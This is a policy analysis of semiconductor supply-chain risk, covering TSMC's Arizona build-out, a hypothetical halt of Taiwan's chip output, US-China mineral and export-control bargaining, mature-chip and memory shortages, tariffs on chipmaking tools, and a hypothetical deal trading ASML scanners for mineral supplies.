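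In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the extra money will pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. Chief executive C.C. Wei gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

Amkor, an American packaging company, could provide packaging in the US sooner. In June, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor in Arizona. Amkor hasn't finished building its campus there, so chips are still flown to Taiwan for packaging.

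### Limits from Taipei and trade terms from Washington

Taiwan's government limits which processes TSMC may use abroad. In late 2025, officials described an "N−2" rule, under which a company's overseas fabs must stay at least two generations behind its most advanced process at home.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC has made 2 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2025 and will start making 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027. A16, a process related to 2 nm that supplies power through the back of the wafer, comes between those dates. If A16 counts as a new generation, 3 nm will be two generations behind when Arizona starts making it. If A16 counts as a version of 2 nm, 3 nm will be only one behind, and Taiwan's government would have to delay the Arizona fab or make an exception. The same problem returns in 2028, when TSMC could start making 2 nm chips in Arizona just as it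 begins making A14, the next full generation, in Taiwan.

The trade terms that Washington and Taipei agreed in January 2026 encourage Taiwanese companies to build fabs in the United States. According to the Commerce Department's summary, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the country, and Taipei would guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. Washington capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. It also promised Taiwanese companies that build American fabs an allowance of imports exempt from its national security tariffs. During construction, a company may import up to 2.5 times the new fab's planned capacity without paying those tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

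A company building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could import the chips from 75,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction, and from 45,000 after the fab opened. This gives companies a reason to always have another fab under construction. But the allowance is worth little unless the US government extends its chip tariff beyond the few products it covered in late November.

American officials had also called for 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity to move to the United States. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that would be "impossible", according to I-Connect007's *Taiwan Pushes Back on U.S., Citing 40% Goal ‘Impossible’* (2026). TSMC's building plans support Cheng's view. The company has 13 plants under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad, some of them in Japan and Germany, so about 70% of its new plants will be in Taiwan. The 13 include two 3 nm fabs in Tainan that should start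 production in 2027 and 2028, NOWnews reports.

### What Intel and Samsung can supply

Intel and Samsung no longer trail TSMC by much in the processes they offer. Both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). However, companies use node names differently, and an early launch is weak evidence of high yield or volume.

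TSMC's competitors are much further behind in volume. Samsung's foundry business sold $12.6 billion of chips in 2025 and TSMC sold $122.5 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Even if Samsung devoted its whole foundry business to TSMC's customers, it could replace only about a tenth of TSMC's sales.

Switching foundries is also slow. Wei told analysts in July that a customer needs about five years to learn a new foundry's technology, run test chips, prepare capacity and raise output, though he has a commercial interest in making a switch look hard. According to IFP's study, chip designers usually start working with a foundry two to three years before production at an advanced node, but that covers only part of the process.

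Intel may be able to help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB method connects dies through small silicon bridges, and the company offers packaging in New Mexico, Malaysia and, with Amkor, South Korea. In July, Wei welcomed EMIB because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. But by October, according to NOWnews, he was saying that TSMC did not intend to give any business to others and that every AI customer was working with TSMC. TrendForce's *Advanced packaging market trends* also describes alternatives to CoWoS from the Taiwanese companies ASE and SPIL. Using them would reduce a designer's dependence on TSMC much more than its dependence on Taiwan.

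Texas might eventually provide more capacity. TSMC has sent teams there to look at sites and is discussing a role in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project, which aims for volume production in the second half of 2028. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it takes part in, but Musk says his companies will run Terafab.

### If Taiwan's output stopped

Suppose Taiwan stopped making chips on 1 January 2027 and Nvidia tried to repeat its 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.9 million chips. For simplicity, suppose they were all Blackwell processors with two dies of about 800 mm² each.

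1. **Dies.** About 64 such dies fit on a wafer. If 75% are usable, a wafer provides 48, enough for 24 processors. At 10,000 wafers a month, the first Arizona fab could make dies for 2.9 million processors a year, or 49% of the target. Apple and all the fab's other customers would have to give up their wafers.
2. **Memory.** SK Hynix and Samsung could cover about 80% of the target, in line with their share of the HBM market.
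3. **Packaging.** If TSMC does 90% of advanced packaging in Taiwan, its competitors do the other 10%, partly in Taiwan and China. If half of that 10% is elsewhere, it covers 5% of the target, or about 300,000 processors. DIGITIMES gives a basis for a higher estimate. It forecast in June 2025 that 28% of the world's 1.3 million wafers of packaging capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", which seems to mean competitors' versions. Half of that would cover 14%, or about 830,000.

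Packaging is the scarcest input, so Nvidia could make roughly 5–14% of a normal year's accelerators.

IFP's study allows a rough check. Its industry sources said that Amkor was packaging most of the H200s Nvidia made for China in early 2026. Nvidia made about 250,000 in roughly three months, a pace of about a million a year. A Blackwell processor has twice as many dies and more memory, so the same lines might package half as many, or 8% of the target. The check is valid only if Amkor packaged the chips outside Taiwan, which the study does not state.

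With enough packaging elsewhere, the limit would rise from 14% at best to 49%. In the near term, a packaging plant in Arizona or South Korea would therefore protect the American supply more than another wafer fab. This holds only for 4 nm chips. Nvidia's Rubin processors need 3 nm wafers, which TSMC can't make outside Taiwan until the third quarter of 2027.

The estimate could be too high, because TSMC's Arizona fab relies on Taiwan for experienced engineers and technical support. Stocks of finished chips and wafers would reduce the impact in the first months. Data centres could also keep running the accelerators they already had, so the main effect of the stoppage would be to halt growth in computing power.

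Replacing Taiwan's chip production would take years. If work in Arizona stayed on schedule, plants there would begin producing 3 nm wafers in late 2027 and packaging chips at large scale a year later, so the worst of the shortage would last about two years. Replacing all of Taiwan's foundries would take far longer. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that it would take at least three years and $350 billion. At TSMC's present investment of $60–64 billion a year, spending that much would take more than five years, and Taiwan has since added a great deal of capacity that would also need replacing.

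### What a blockade or war might cost

Published estimates differ mainly in the event they assume. The 2021 study covered only a halt in chip production. In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group modelled a blockade, and in January 2024, Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion of lost revenue for electronics makers |
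| Rhodium Group, 2022 | A blockade halts Taiwan's trade, with no sanctions or military response | Over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A year-long blockade | 5% of world output: 8.9% of China's, 3.3% of America's |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A war that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output: 16.7% of China's, 6.7% of America's |

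Rhodium counts economic activity at risk, some of which companies would recover, while Bloomberg estimates output lost in the first year. Their figures should therefore not be added together or treated as a range for one event. Bloomberg's figures also include the effects of sanctions, financial shocks and disrupted shipping, so they don't isolate the cost of losing chips.

All of these estimates probably understate the chips' current value. TSMC's sales rose 36% in 2025, and the company expects them to grow about 44% in 2026. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, made up 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

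### Whether more Chinese fabs would weaken deterrence

Many commentators think Taiwan's chip industry helps to protect it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". In one version, Beijing holds back from attacking partly because a war would cut off chips that Chinese industry can't replace. If easing US export controls on chipmaking tools gave China more fabs, it would lose less in a war and the shield would weaken. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, extended this reasoning in 2025, arguing that Washington should tighten the tool controls but let Chinese companies have chips made at TSMC again, so that China would have more to lose.

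US limits on Chinese orders at TSMC, and Beijing's own limits on imports of American chips, have already removed much of this dependence, which weakens the argument. Chinese phone and computer makers still buy processors from TSMC's most advanced lines, but more immersion scanners would not let Chinese fabs match those lines. Easing restrictions on EUV sales could let them do so after several years, so the argument is strongest against that change.

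Others think China's need for TSMC does little to deter it from using force against Taiwan. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty and long predates the chip industry. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses a sixth of its economic output, and extra fabs would not prevent most of that loss. Being able to make more 7 nm processors at home would hardly change the decision of a government willing to accept such a loss.

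This reply is persuasive about the decision to start a war but less persuasive about a long war. Lost output is a poor measure of what chips are worth to a country at war, which might value a small supply for weapons and AI far above its market price. A blockade might also seem less risky to Beijing if it expected China's chip supply to hold up better than America's.

TSMC's fabs would be of little use to China if it seized them, because they need foreign parts, chemicals, software and service engineers. Bloomberg News also reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners in Taiwan. China would gain more by denying the fabs to others than by trying to run them. This weakens the case for easing tool controls to make Taiwan safer, which some people argue on the grounds that the controls give China a reason to seize TSMC.

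Easing the controls on immersion scanners or American tools would probably change the risk of an attack on Taiwan very little, but it could have more effect on how Nvidia's and Huawei's output compare afterwards. Based on the performance figures in IFP's study, a Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s. At that ratio, the 300,000–830,000 processors that Nvidia could still make after an attack would equal 0.7–1.9 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026.

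| Case | Nvidia's yearly output compared with Huawei's |
|---|---|
| 2026, Taiwan producing normally | 26 times |
| Taiwan stopped, Huawei's output unchanged | 0.8 to 2.1 times |
| Taiwan stopped, Huawei's output doubled by a broad easing | 0.4 to 1.1 times |

Most of the change comes from losing Taiwan and would happen even if the US kept its restrictions. Broadly easing them could then put China ahead in the computing power added each year. This lead would take time to matter, because the AI Index estimated the world's existing stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with Huawei contributing only a small share. China might also be unable to sustain its output in a war. Its fabs would probably lose access to ASML's engineers and Japanese chemicals, and about a third of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

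Easing the tool controls would not offset this risk for American buyers. No plausible easing would lead Chinese fabs to make Nvidia's processors, and if Taiwan's output stopped, the tools in those fabs would be unavailable. Packaging plants in Arizona and South Korea would help whether or not Washington changed the controls.

### Whether H200s for China displace American chips

Selling finished chips to China can also reduce the American supply, because TSMC makes those chips too. The January 2026 licensing policy requires exporters to certify that H200 sales will neither delay American orders nor use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The policy does not specify how to test these claims. IFP's March 2026 study proposes a method, with separate tests for chips in stock and new production.

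Selling chips from stock to China displaces an American order if any US customer would have bought them at the same price. IFP finds only weak evidence of such displacement. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 a chip when online prices in the US were $30,000–34,000, and some large customers could reportedly pay as little as $17,000. BIS would need Nvidia's private order and price data to settle the question.

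New production displaces American chips if three conditions hold:

- The H200 and the chips that American customers want use the same input.
- That input is scarce.
- American customers would otherwise have received it.

IFP found that all three conditions very likely held in 2026, for wafers, memory and packaging alike.

| Input | What the H200 shares with newer chips | Evidence of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
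| Wafers | The 4 nm tools that make Blackwell, 85–90% of which can also serve 3 nm | Demand for 3 nm wafers was three times capacity in November 2025 |
| Memory | The same eight-die HBM3E stacks as the B200 | All three major suppliers had sold out for 2026 |
| Packaging | TSMC's CoWoS lines, including the type that Google's TPU v7 uses | Orders exceeded capacity until at least mid-2026 |

The best evidence for the third condition comes from Nvidia. When Beijing held up import approvals in March, the company reportedly moved H200 capacity to Rubin chips for American customers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) had similarly concluded in December that Chinese demand would compete directly with demand from existing customers.

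IFP estimates the loss by comparing how much memory the chips need. An H200 needs six HBM stacks and a B200 needs eight, so each H200 displaces 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. Because the B200 is faster, the United States loses about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 would have displaced up to 187,500 B200s for American customers, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents, which is just under 2% of Nvidia's output for the year. Making 900,000 new H200s, roughly the initial export ceiling, would have displaced nearly 7% of that output.

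These figures are upper limits because IFP assumes that memory suppliers can't produce any extra stacks, and because some of the memory made for the H200 could have gone to customers outside the United States. The conclusion about packaging is also weaker than those about wafers and memory, because Amkor was packaging most of the Chinese order and nobody outside the company knows how much spare capacity it had. Direct competition for memory will decrease as American buyers move to Rubin, which uses HBM4, although SK Hynix and Micron make the dies for HBM4 and the H200's memory on the same production lines.

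Easing the controls on chipmaking tools would not take wafers or packaging from TSMC's American customers, because Chinese fabs process their own wafers. It could lengthen some waits for tools. It might also free some capacity at TSMC if it led Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, but the gain would be small because Beijing already limits those purchases.

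## Checking US exposure to Chinese minerals, mature chips and imported tools

After Washington expanded its tool controls in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Supporters of easing can therefore argue that it would protect the supply of minerals. They can also argue that more tools for Chinese fabs would make chips for cars and appliances cheaper.

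One way to test these claims is to list what the American chip supply chain buys abroad, who sells each item, and how a change in the tool controls would affect its supply.

| Item | Main foreign sellers | Likely effect of easing | Likely effect of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium, antimony, rare earths | China | Beijing might extend its pause on export curbs | Beijing could let the curbs return |
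| Mature chips | China, Taiwan | Small, because most mature Chinese fabs can already buy tools | Slower growth in supply and higher prices |
| Ordinary memory chips | South Korea, with a small share from China | Slightly more supply from about 2028 | Slower growth at Chinese memory makers |
| Chipmaking tools | Netherlands, Japan | Longer waits for some machines | More machines for buyers outside China |

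### What the minerals do

Gallium goes into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which suit radio and power chips better than silicon does. Germanium goes into infrared lenses, optical fibre and silicon-germanium chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* explains. Antimony goes into some compound semiconductors and the flame retardants in electronics. Rare earths matter more for chipmaking tools. The motors that position wafers use strong rare-earth magnets, and a coating of yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching chambers from plasma.

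| Material | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary low-purity metal |
| Germanium | Largest producer and exporter, share unknown |
| Antimony | 36% of mining |
| Rare earths | 91% of refining, 94% of magnets |

The gallium and antimony shares are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. The rare-earth shares come from a weaker source, Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). China's share of mining can understate dependence on China, because ore from other countries may still go there for refining.

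If these minerals were lost, the makers of radio chips, power chips and optical parts would run short first. Data centres need power chips for their power supplies and optical parts for their fibre links. The loss would not immediately stop TSMC from making Nvidia's processor dies, since those are mostly silicon.

### The bargain over export curbs

China began restricting gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and later added antimony. After it fully banned sales to the United States in December 2024, American buyers ran short and some rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). China put controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and announced much wider ones in October.

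Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China paused its October controls and the mineral ban, while the United States paused some of its tariffs and the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. Lowenkron (2025) reported in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* that China would also issue general licences for these minerals. The White House said the licences would in effect remove the older controls as well.

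A year later, many of China's older export controls are still in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States. Exporters still need Chinese licences, and China still bans sales to US military users. An American company that makes gallium nitride chips for military radar therefore benefits little from the truce.

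When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months. The pauses now end on these dates:

| Pause | Government | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Tariff relief | Both | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 January 2027 |

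Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the rare-earth pause also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China separately extended a two-month pause on export controls against 16 American organisations from 10 November. Suppliers to these organisations still have to apply for licences.

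If Washington let the Affiliates Rule return on 10 January, Beijing would have 17 days before the second January deadline to see how strictly BIS applied it and decide whether to ban gallium again.

### Whether easing buys lasting supply

So far, easing has secured a one-year pause the first time and a two-month pause the second. Einar Tangen, a Beijing-based analyst cited in Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*, called the latest extension "a temporary sandbag". Chinese commentators describe it more warmly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the state newspaper Global Times that it showed goodwill and flexibility. Buyers cannot take either comment as assurance about supplies in February.

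Two months is also too short for a company to change suppliers. Research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*, found that affected American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Mint expects many companies to keep their alternative suppliers even when tensions ease, because the curbs could return. A short pause still lets companies build a stockpile. A chipmaker that buys gallium at twice its normal rate for two months ends up with two extra months of supply.

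Domestic production is also unlikely to close the gap soon. In November, Trump said the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Even on that timeline, the country would need about four more two-month extensions after January. Freedom Bunker calls the forecast overly optimistic and says China should remain dominant until at least 2030.

Tightening the tool controls puts mineral supplies at risk, as the December 2024 ban showed, but Beijing doesn't restrict minerals in response to every new US measure. In mid-November 2026 Washington limited Chinese companies' access to AI chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause in its mineral restrictions. One case is weak evidence, particularly since the extension lasts only two months,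 so Beijing can reconsider once Congress has voted on the MATCH Act. According to IO+, observers expect Beijing to retaliate against that act, perhaps by further limiting raw material exports.

The existing bargain is balanced, in that either government can end its pause within weeks. Trading tools for minerals would be less balanced, because Chinese fabs would keep the machines for years, while Beijing could stop gallium exports as soon as the last machine arrived. It's also unclear whether Beijing would ask for tools. In the 2025 talks, it asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory instead. Easing tool controls could help renew the truce in January, but nothing since 2023 suggests that it would secure mineral supplies beyond the next extension.

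### China's penalties for obeying foreign sanctions

Beijing can also respond to tighter controls by putting legal pressure on foreign companies. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten them with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

Suppose ASML has agreed to maintain a Chinese fab's scanners until 2029, and the MATCH Act then bars it from doing so without a US licence. Stopping would risk a Chinese penalty, and continuing without a licence would break US law. ASML's exposure would depend partly on whether the contract excuses either side when a government refuses a licence, and on how willing Beijing is to punish a company whose machines Chinese fabs need.

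The decrees also make an easing harder to reverse. If Washington relaxed the controls for two years, toolmakers would sign new sales and service contracts in China. Restoring the controls would force them to break those contracts too, which would give them more reason to lobby for keeping the easing.

### How much of the world's mature chips China makes

An earlier estimate put China's share of the world's mature chip production at 34% in 2023, with a projected rise to 47% in 2027. Newer figures range from 22% to 70% because they measure different things.

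| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips made at 28 nm, 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Orders for mature chips at contract fabs, late 2025 to early 2026 | 70%, up from 52% in 2023 |
| Mature chip capacity, forecast for 2027 | 39% |
| Capacity on 8-inch wafers, forecast for 2026 | 22% |
| Planned growth in mature capacity on 12-inch wafers | Nearly 70% |

The 28 nm figure is from the Hindustan Times. The figures for orders and total capacity are from 鉅亨網's *中國豪奪全球70%成熟製程訂單 美禁令成最強助攻*, a Taiwanese report that cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo for the orders. The industry association SEMI's 8-inch forecast appears in 凤凰网's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！* (2026). TrendForce's growth estimate is in Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026).

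China's current share of the whole mature sector is probably about 40%. Its share was 34% in 2023, and the two forecasts for 2027 are 39% and 47%. A steady rise to those levels would put it at 38% or 44% in 2026. This estimate is rough because the forecasts may define mature chips differently. The 70% share of orders is higher partly because it leaves out companies that make their own chips, as many suppliers of car and industrial chips do.

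World shares also overstate how much American companies buy directly from Chinese fabs. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that Chinese contract chipmakers filled their fabs and raised prices largely on orders from Chinese customers. Many of those chips reach the United States inside finished goods. To know its exposure, an American company has to ask its suppliers which fab made each chip on a circuit board, even those that cost a few cents.

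A shortage of inexpensive chips threatened car production in 2025, when the Chinese plants of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia stopped shipping. Beijing agreed to let the shipments resume as part of the October truce. Carmakers can usually redesign a board to use another supplier's chip, but they have to test the replacement first, and unfinished cars can't leave the factory in the meantime.

### More chips now or less dependence later

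Mature chips are already getting scarcer. TSMC needs space and equipment for advanced chips, so it cut monthly output at its main 28 nm plant from about 200,000 wafers to 150,000 in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Крупнейший в мире производитель TSMC сократил выпуск 28-нм чипов на четверть* (2026). TSMC plans to convert the plant to 4 nm. TrendForce expects the world's 8-inch wafer capacity to keep shrinking until mid-2027, while AI servers need more of the power chips made on those wafers. Chip designers expect the shortage to outlast the one that followed the pandemic, according to Liu's *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (2026).

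Chinese fabs are supplying most of the new capacity. To illustrate the trade-off for tool controls, suppose the world can make 100 units of mature chips, 40 of them in China, and chipmakers plan to add capacity for 10 more, 7 of them in China.

| Case | World capacity | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese fabs get the tools | 110 | 43% |
| Chinese fabs get no new tools | 103 | 39% |

Without the tools, the world would have about 6% fewer mature chips than planned, but China's share would stop growing. Prices would rise, which would encourage fabs elsewhere to expand. Expanding is hard for them now because Chinese fabs can reportedly make mature chips for 30–40% less.

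Fabs outside China would need years to fill the gap. GlobalFoundries, the largest American contract maker of mature chips, is adding a fab in Malta, New York, that should triple the site's capacity over the next decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. Taiwan's UMC plans to start production with Intel on a 12 nm process in 2027, which could take over some work from older nodes if customers redesign their chips for it.

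This trade-off says more about new restrictions than about easing the present ones. Because unlisted mature fabs can already buy most tools, relaxing the controls on advanced fabs would add few mature chips. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would affect mature production in two ways:

- **The scanner ban.** Fabs use immersion scanners for the finest layers of 28 nm chips. The Hindustan Times expects that China could not expand 28 nm production without new machines, though fabs with spare scanners could continue for a while. Many older power chips don't need immersion scanners at all.
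- **The named companies.** The act would restrict supplies to every fab that SMIC and Hua Hong own, including those that make power chips. Nexchip, the third-largest Chinese contract chipmaker, isn't named, but it would also lose access to new immersion scanners.

Exempting mature fabs from the MATCH Act would protect the current growth in supply. But a fab can use the same scanner for 28 nm and 7 nm chips, and some of SMIC's officially mature fabs may be making more advanced chips than SMIC admits.

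### The memory shortage

Ordinary memory is much scarcer than mature logic because AI data centres are taking so much of it. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per bit was about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Older types are scarce as well. The price of a common chip using DDR4, which came out in 2014, reached a record $27.50 in October.

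Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from late 2027 to 2030. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* says it should last at least until new factories open in 2028, and SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030. Jason Chen, chief executive of the computer maker Acer, expects prices of ordinary components to start falling in the second half of 2027. He suggests that memory suppliers are exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys a lot of memory and would benefit from lower prices.

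The industry is counting on Chinese memory makers to bring prices down. Li (2026), in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*, reports that CXMT is expanding capacity and testing Chinese-made tools. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*, CXMT and YMTC have only about 10% of the market, and their prices follow everyone else's. Any extra supply still helps buyers by putting downward pressure on the market price, even if the two companies don't undercut their rivals.

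Easing the restrictions could add only a little to the world's DRAM supply. If CXMT makes about 10% of the world's DRAM and easing raised its output by a fifth, world supply would rise by about 2%. Counterpoint, a market research firm, expects the industry's total capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. CXMT would also need about a year after approval to receive and tune the tools, so the extra memory would arrive in 2028, along with output from the new factories elsewhere.

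Tightening would have a slightly larger effect. If CXMT had planned to grow as fast as the rest of the industry but could not grow at all, world capacity in 2028 would be about 3% lower than otherwise. CXMT's stockpile of tools would delay and reduce the loss, but a 3% loss could still raise prices noticeably in a market this short of supply. Congress would have to weigh this cost of the MATCH Act to phone and computer buyers against the high-bandwidth memory that CXMT could otherwise make for Chinese AI chips with the same tools.

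### Tariffs on chips and tools

Tariffs could raise the price of the Dutch and Japanese machines that American fabs need. The January 2026 proclamation on chips and tools relies on Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to the proclamation in the Federal Register, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs.

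The current 25% duty on certain advanced chips is the first of two phases the Commerce Secretary recommended. The second phase, still unannounced in late November, would impose a broader tariff after trade talks end, with reductions for companies that invest in American chip production. That tariff could also cover chipmaking tools.

The exemption for data centres accounts for most of the money at stake so far. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, finds that $143.2 billion of computer imports largely escaped the duty in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have cost $36 billion in those six months. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the Commerce Secretary had to give the president a market update by 1 July that could lead to a change in the exemption, but the department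 had not published it by late August. A technology industry association estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. The estimate is plausible if the duty covered whole servers, though the association's members would be among those paying it.

Taiwan has already negotiated its terms for the second phase. Chips beyond its duty-free allowance would face a duty of at most 15%. 聯合新聞網's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅* reports that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in early December that officials were discussing with the Commerce Department which supply-chain goods the exemption would also cover. Taiwan wants machine tools and materials included.

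On 25 November, Washington proposed separate tariffs under a law against unfair trade practices, with rates of up to 15% for the European Union and Japan. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* adds that the rate for both could rise to 20% if Washington found their trade commitments unsatisfactory. The proposal exempts most chipmaking tools, so these rates would matter to fabs only if the final version dropped that exemption.

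### What a tariff adds to the cost of a fab

The increase depends on how much of the fab's cost goes on tools and how many of those tools are imports:

Added cost = tools' share of the fab's cost × share of tools imported × duty rate

A $20 billion fab that puts 75% of its budget into tools would spend $15 billion on them. Imports might make up 40% of that spending, since lithography accounts for about a quarter of world tool spending and Japanese machines add to that. The share could reach 70% if many of the fab's Applied Materials and Lam Research machines were made abroad, because customs officials go by where a machine was made, not who owns the factory.

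| Duty on tools | 40% of tools imported | 70% of tools imported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 billion (3%) | $1.1 billion (5%) |
| 15% | $0.9 billion (4.5%) | $1.6 billion (8%) |
| 25% | $1.5 billion (7.5%) | $2.6 billion (13%) |

The table assumes the fab pays the whole duty. Toolmakers sometimes pay part of a tariff to keep a customer, but ASML expects more orders than it can fill until at least 2028, so it has little reason to offer discounts. A 15% duty would add nearly $60 million to the price of its most expensive scanner.

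If TSMC spent its planned $265 billion in Arizona in the same proportions as the example and imported 40% of its tools, a 15% duty would cost it about $12 billion, enough to build a smaller advanced fab. Exempting tools from the tariff would therefore do more for American chip production than easing tool exports to China, and it would not help Chinese fabs.

### Barring Chinese tools from American fabs

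American fabs could also become dependent on Chinese machines. The Chip EQUIP Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban most kinds of complete Chinese machines, including lithography scanners and wafer saws, from subsidised projects for ten years. The ban leaves out parts, so an American toolmaker could still sell a subsidised fab a machine with a Chinese pump or chamber.

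The Commerce Secretary could waive the ban if American and allied companies could not supply enough tools of satisfactory quality. The Secretary could also waive it on national security grounds, or for a foreign machine that a Chinese company had only refurbished. The ban would not apply to fabs that took no federal money.

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House in November 2025 and in the Senate that December. The Senate version was still in committee in June 2026, and neither chamber is known to have passed it since.

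The sponsors want to keep federal subsidies from supporting Chinese toolmakers. House Science Committee Democrats say in a summary that Beijing has invested more than $40 billion in the industry and that Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market passed 10% by 2024. That share is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 3.2% for 2023, and it may cover only some types of tool.

The ban would probably cost American fabs little today, because few Chinese machines match foreign ones yet, but it would cost more as Chinese tools improved. If Washington eased the controls on American parts for Chinese toolmakers, those companies could build better and cheaper machines, and American makers of mature chips would have more reason to buy them. The Chip EQUIP Act would then be more important, and complying with it would be more expensive.

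## Setting conditions on an easing and watching its effects

In a hypothetical deal, Beijing guarantees two years of gallium, germanium, antimony and rare-earth exports to the United States. In return, Washington and The Hague let ASML sell immersion DUV scanners to Chinese fabs that declare 28 nm production, and service the machines on site. A real offer could raise the same questions when the trade truce expires in January 2027.

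### Which rules the proposal would change

Under the rules of early December 2026, the proposal would mainly change Dutch licensing. The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and better models since 2023, and for the less capable NXT:1980i since September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports that the Dutch government can still approve individual sales of the 1980i, and cites an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese fabs bought 89 of these machines in 2025. ASML also still services scanners in China, so the proposal would largely guarantee existing trade.

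An exemption for 28 nm fabs would change much more if Congress passes the MATCH Act, because it would then have to override both the ban on immersion scanners and the restrictions on the five named companies. If the final act keeps the licensing power in the House text, the administration might be able to grant the exemption without a new law. The rest of this example assumes that the act passes and that Washington then grants the exemption.

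### Three cases for AI chips

Bernstein expects China to need about 220 immersion scanners in 2027–28. At ASML's planned 2027 output, China could buy about 110 during an eight-month grace period if it took every machine. The example uses 90, about as many as China bought in 2024, because ASML's other customers want scanners too. The exemption would let China buy more of the remaining scanners it needs.

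Ninety scanners running 70% of the time could make about 152 million exposures a year. Assuming 45 exposures per 28 nm wafer, that is enough for 3.4 million wafers, compared with about 1.5 million at 7 nm. The cases below use the earlier method to convert scanner time into accelerators, assuming a 40% yield and two Ascend 950 dies per accelerator.

| Case | New scanner time spent on AI dies | Accelerators those dies could supply per year | Share China could not have made otherwise | Extra accelerators per year |
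|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Middle | 1% | 420,000 | 10% | 42,000 |
| High | 5% | 2.1 million | 100% | 2.1 million |

The middle case adds the equivalent of about 21,000 H100s a year, or about 2% of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. The high case adds about a million, which would more than double Huawei's output. Packaging losses would reduce both figures.

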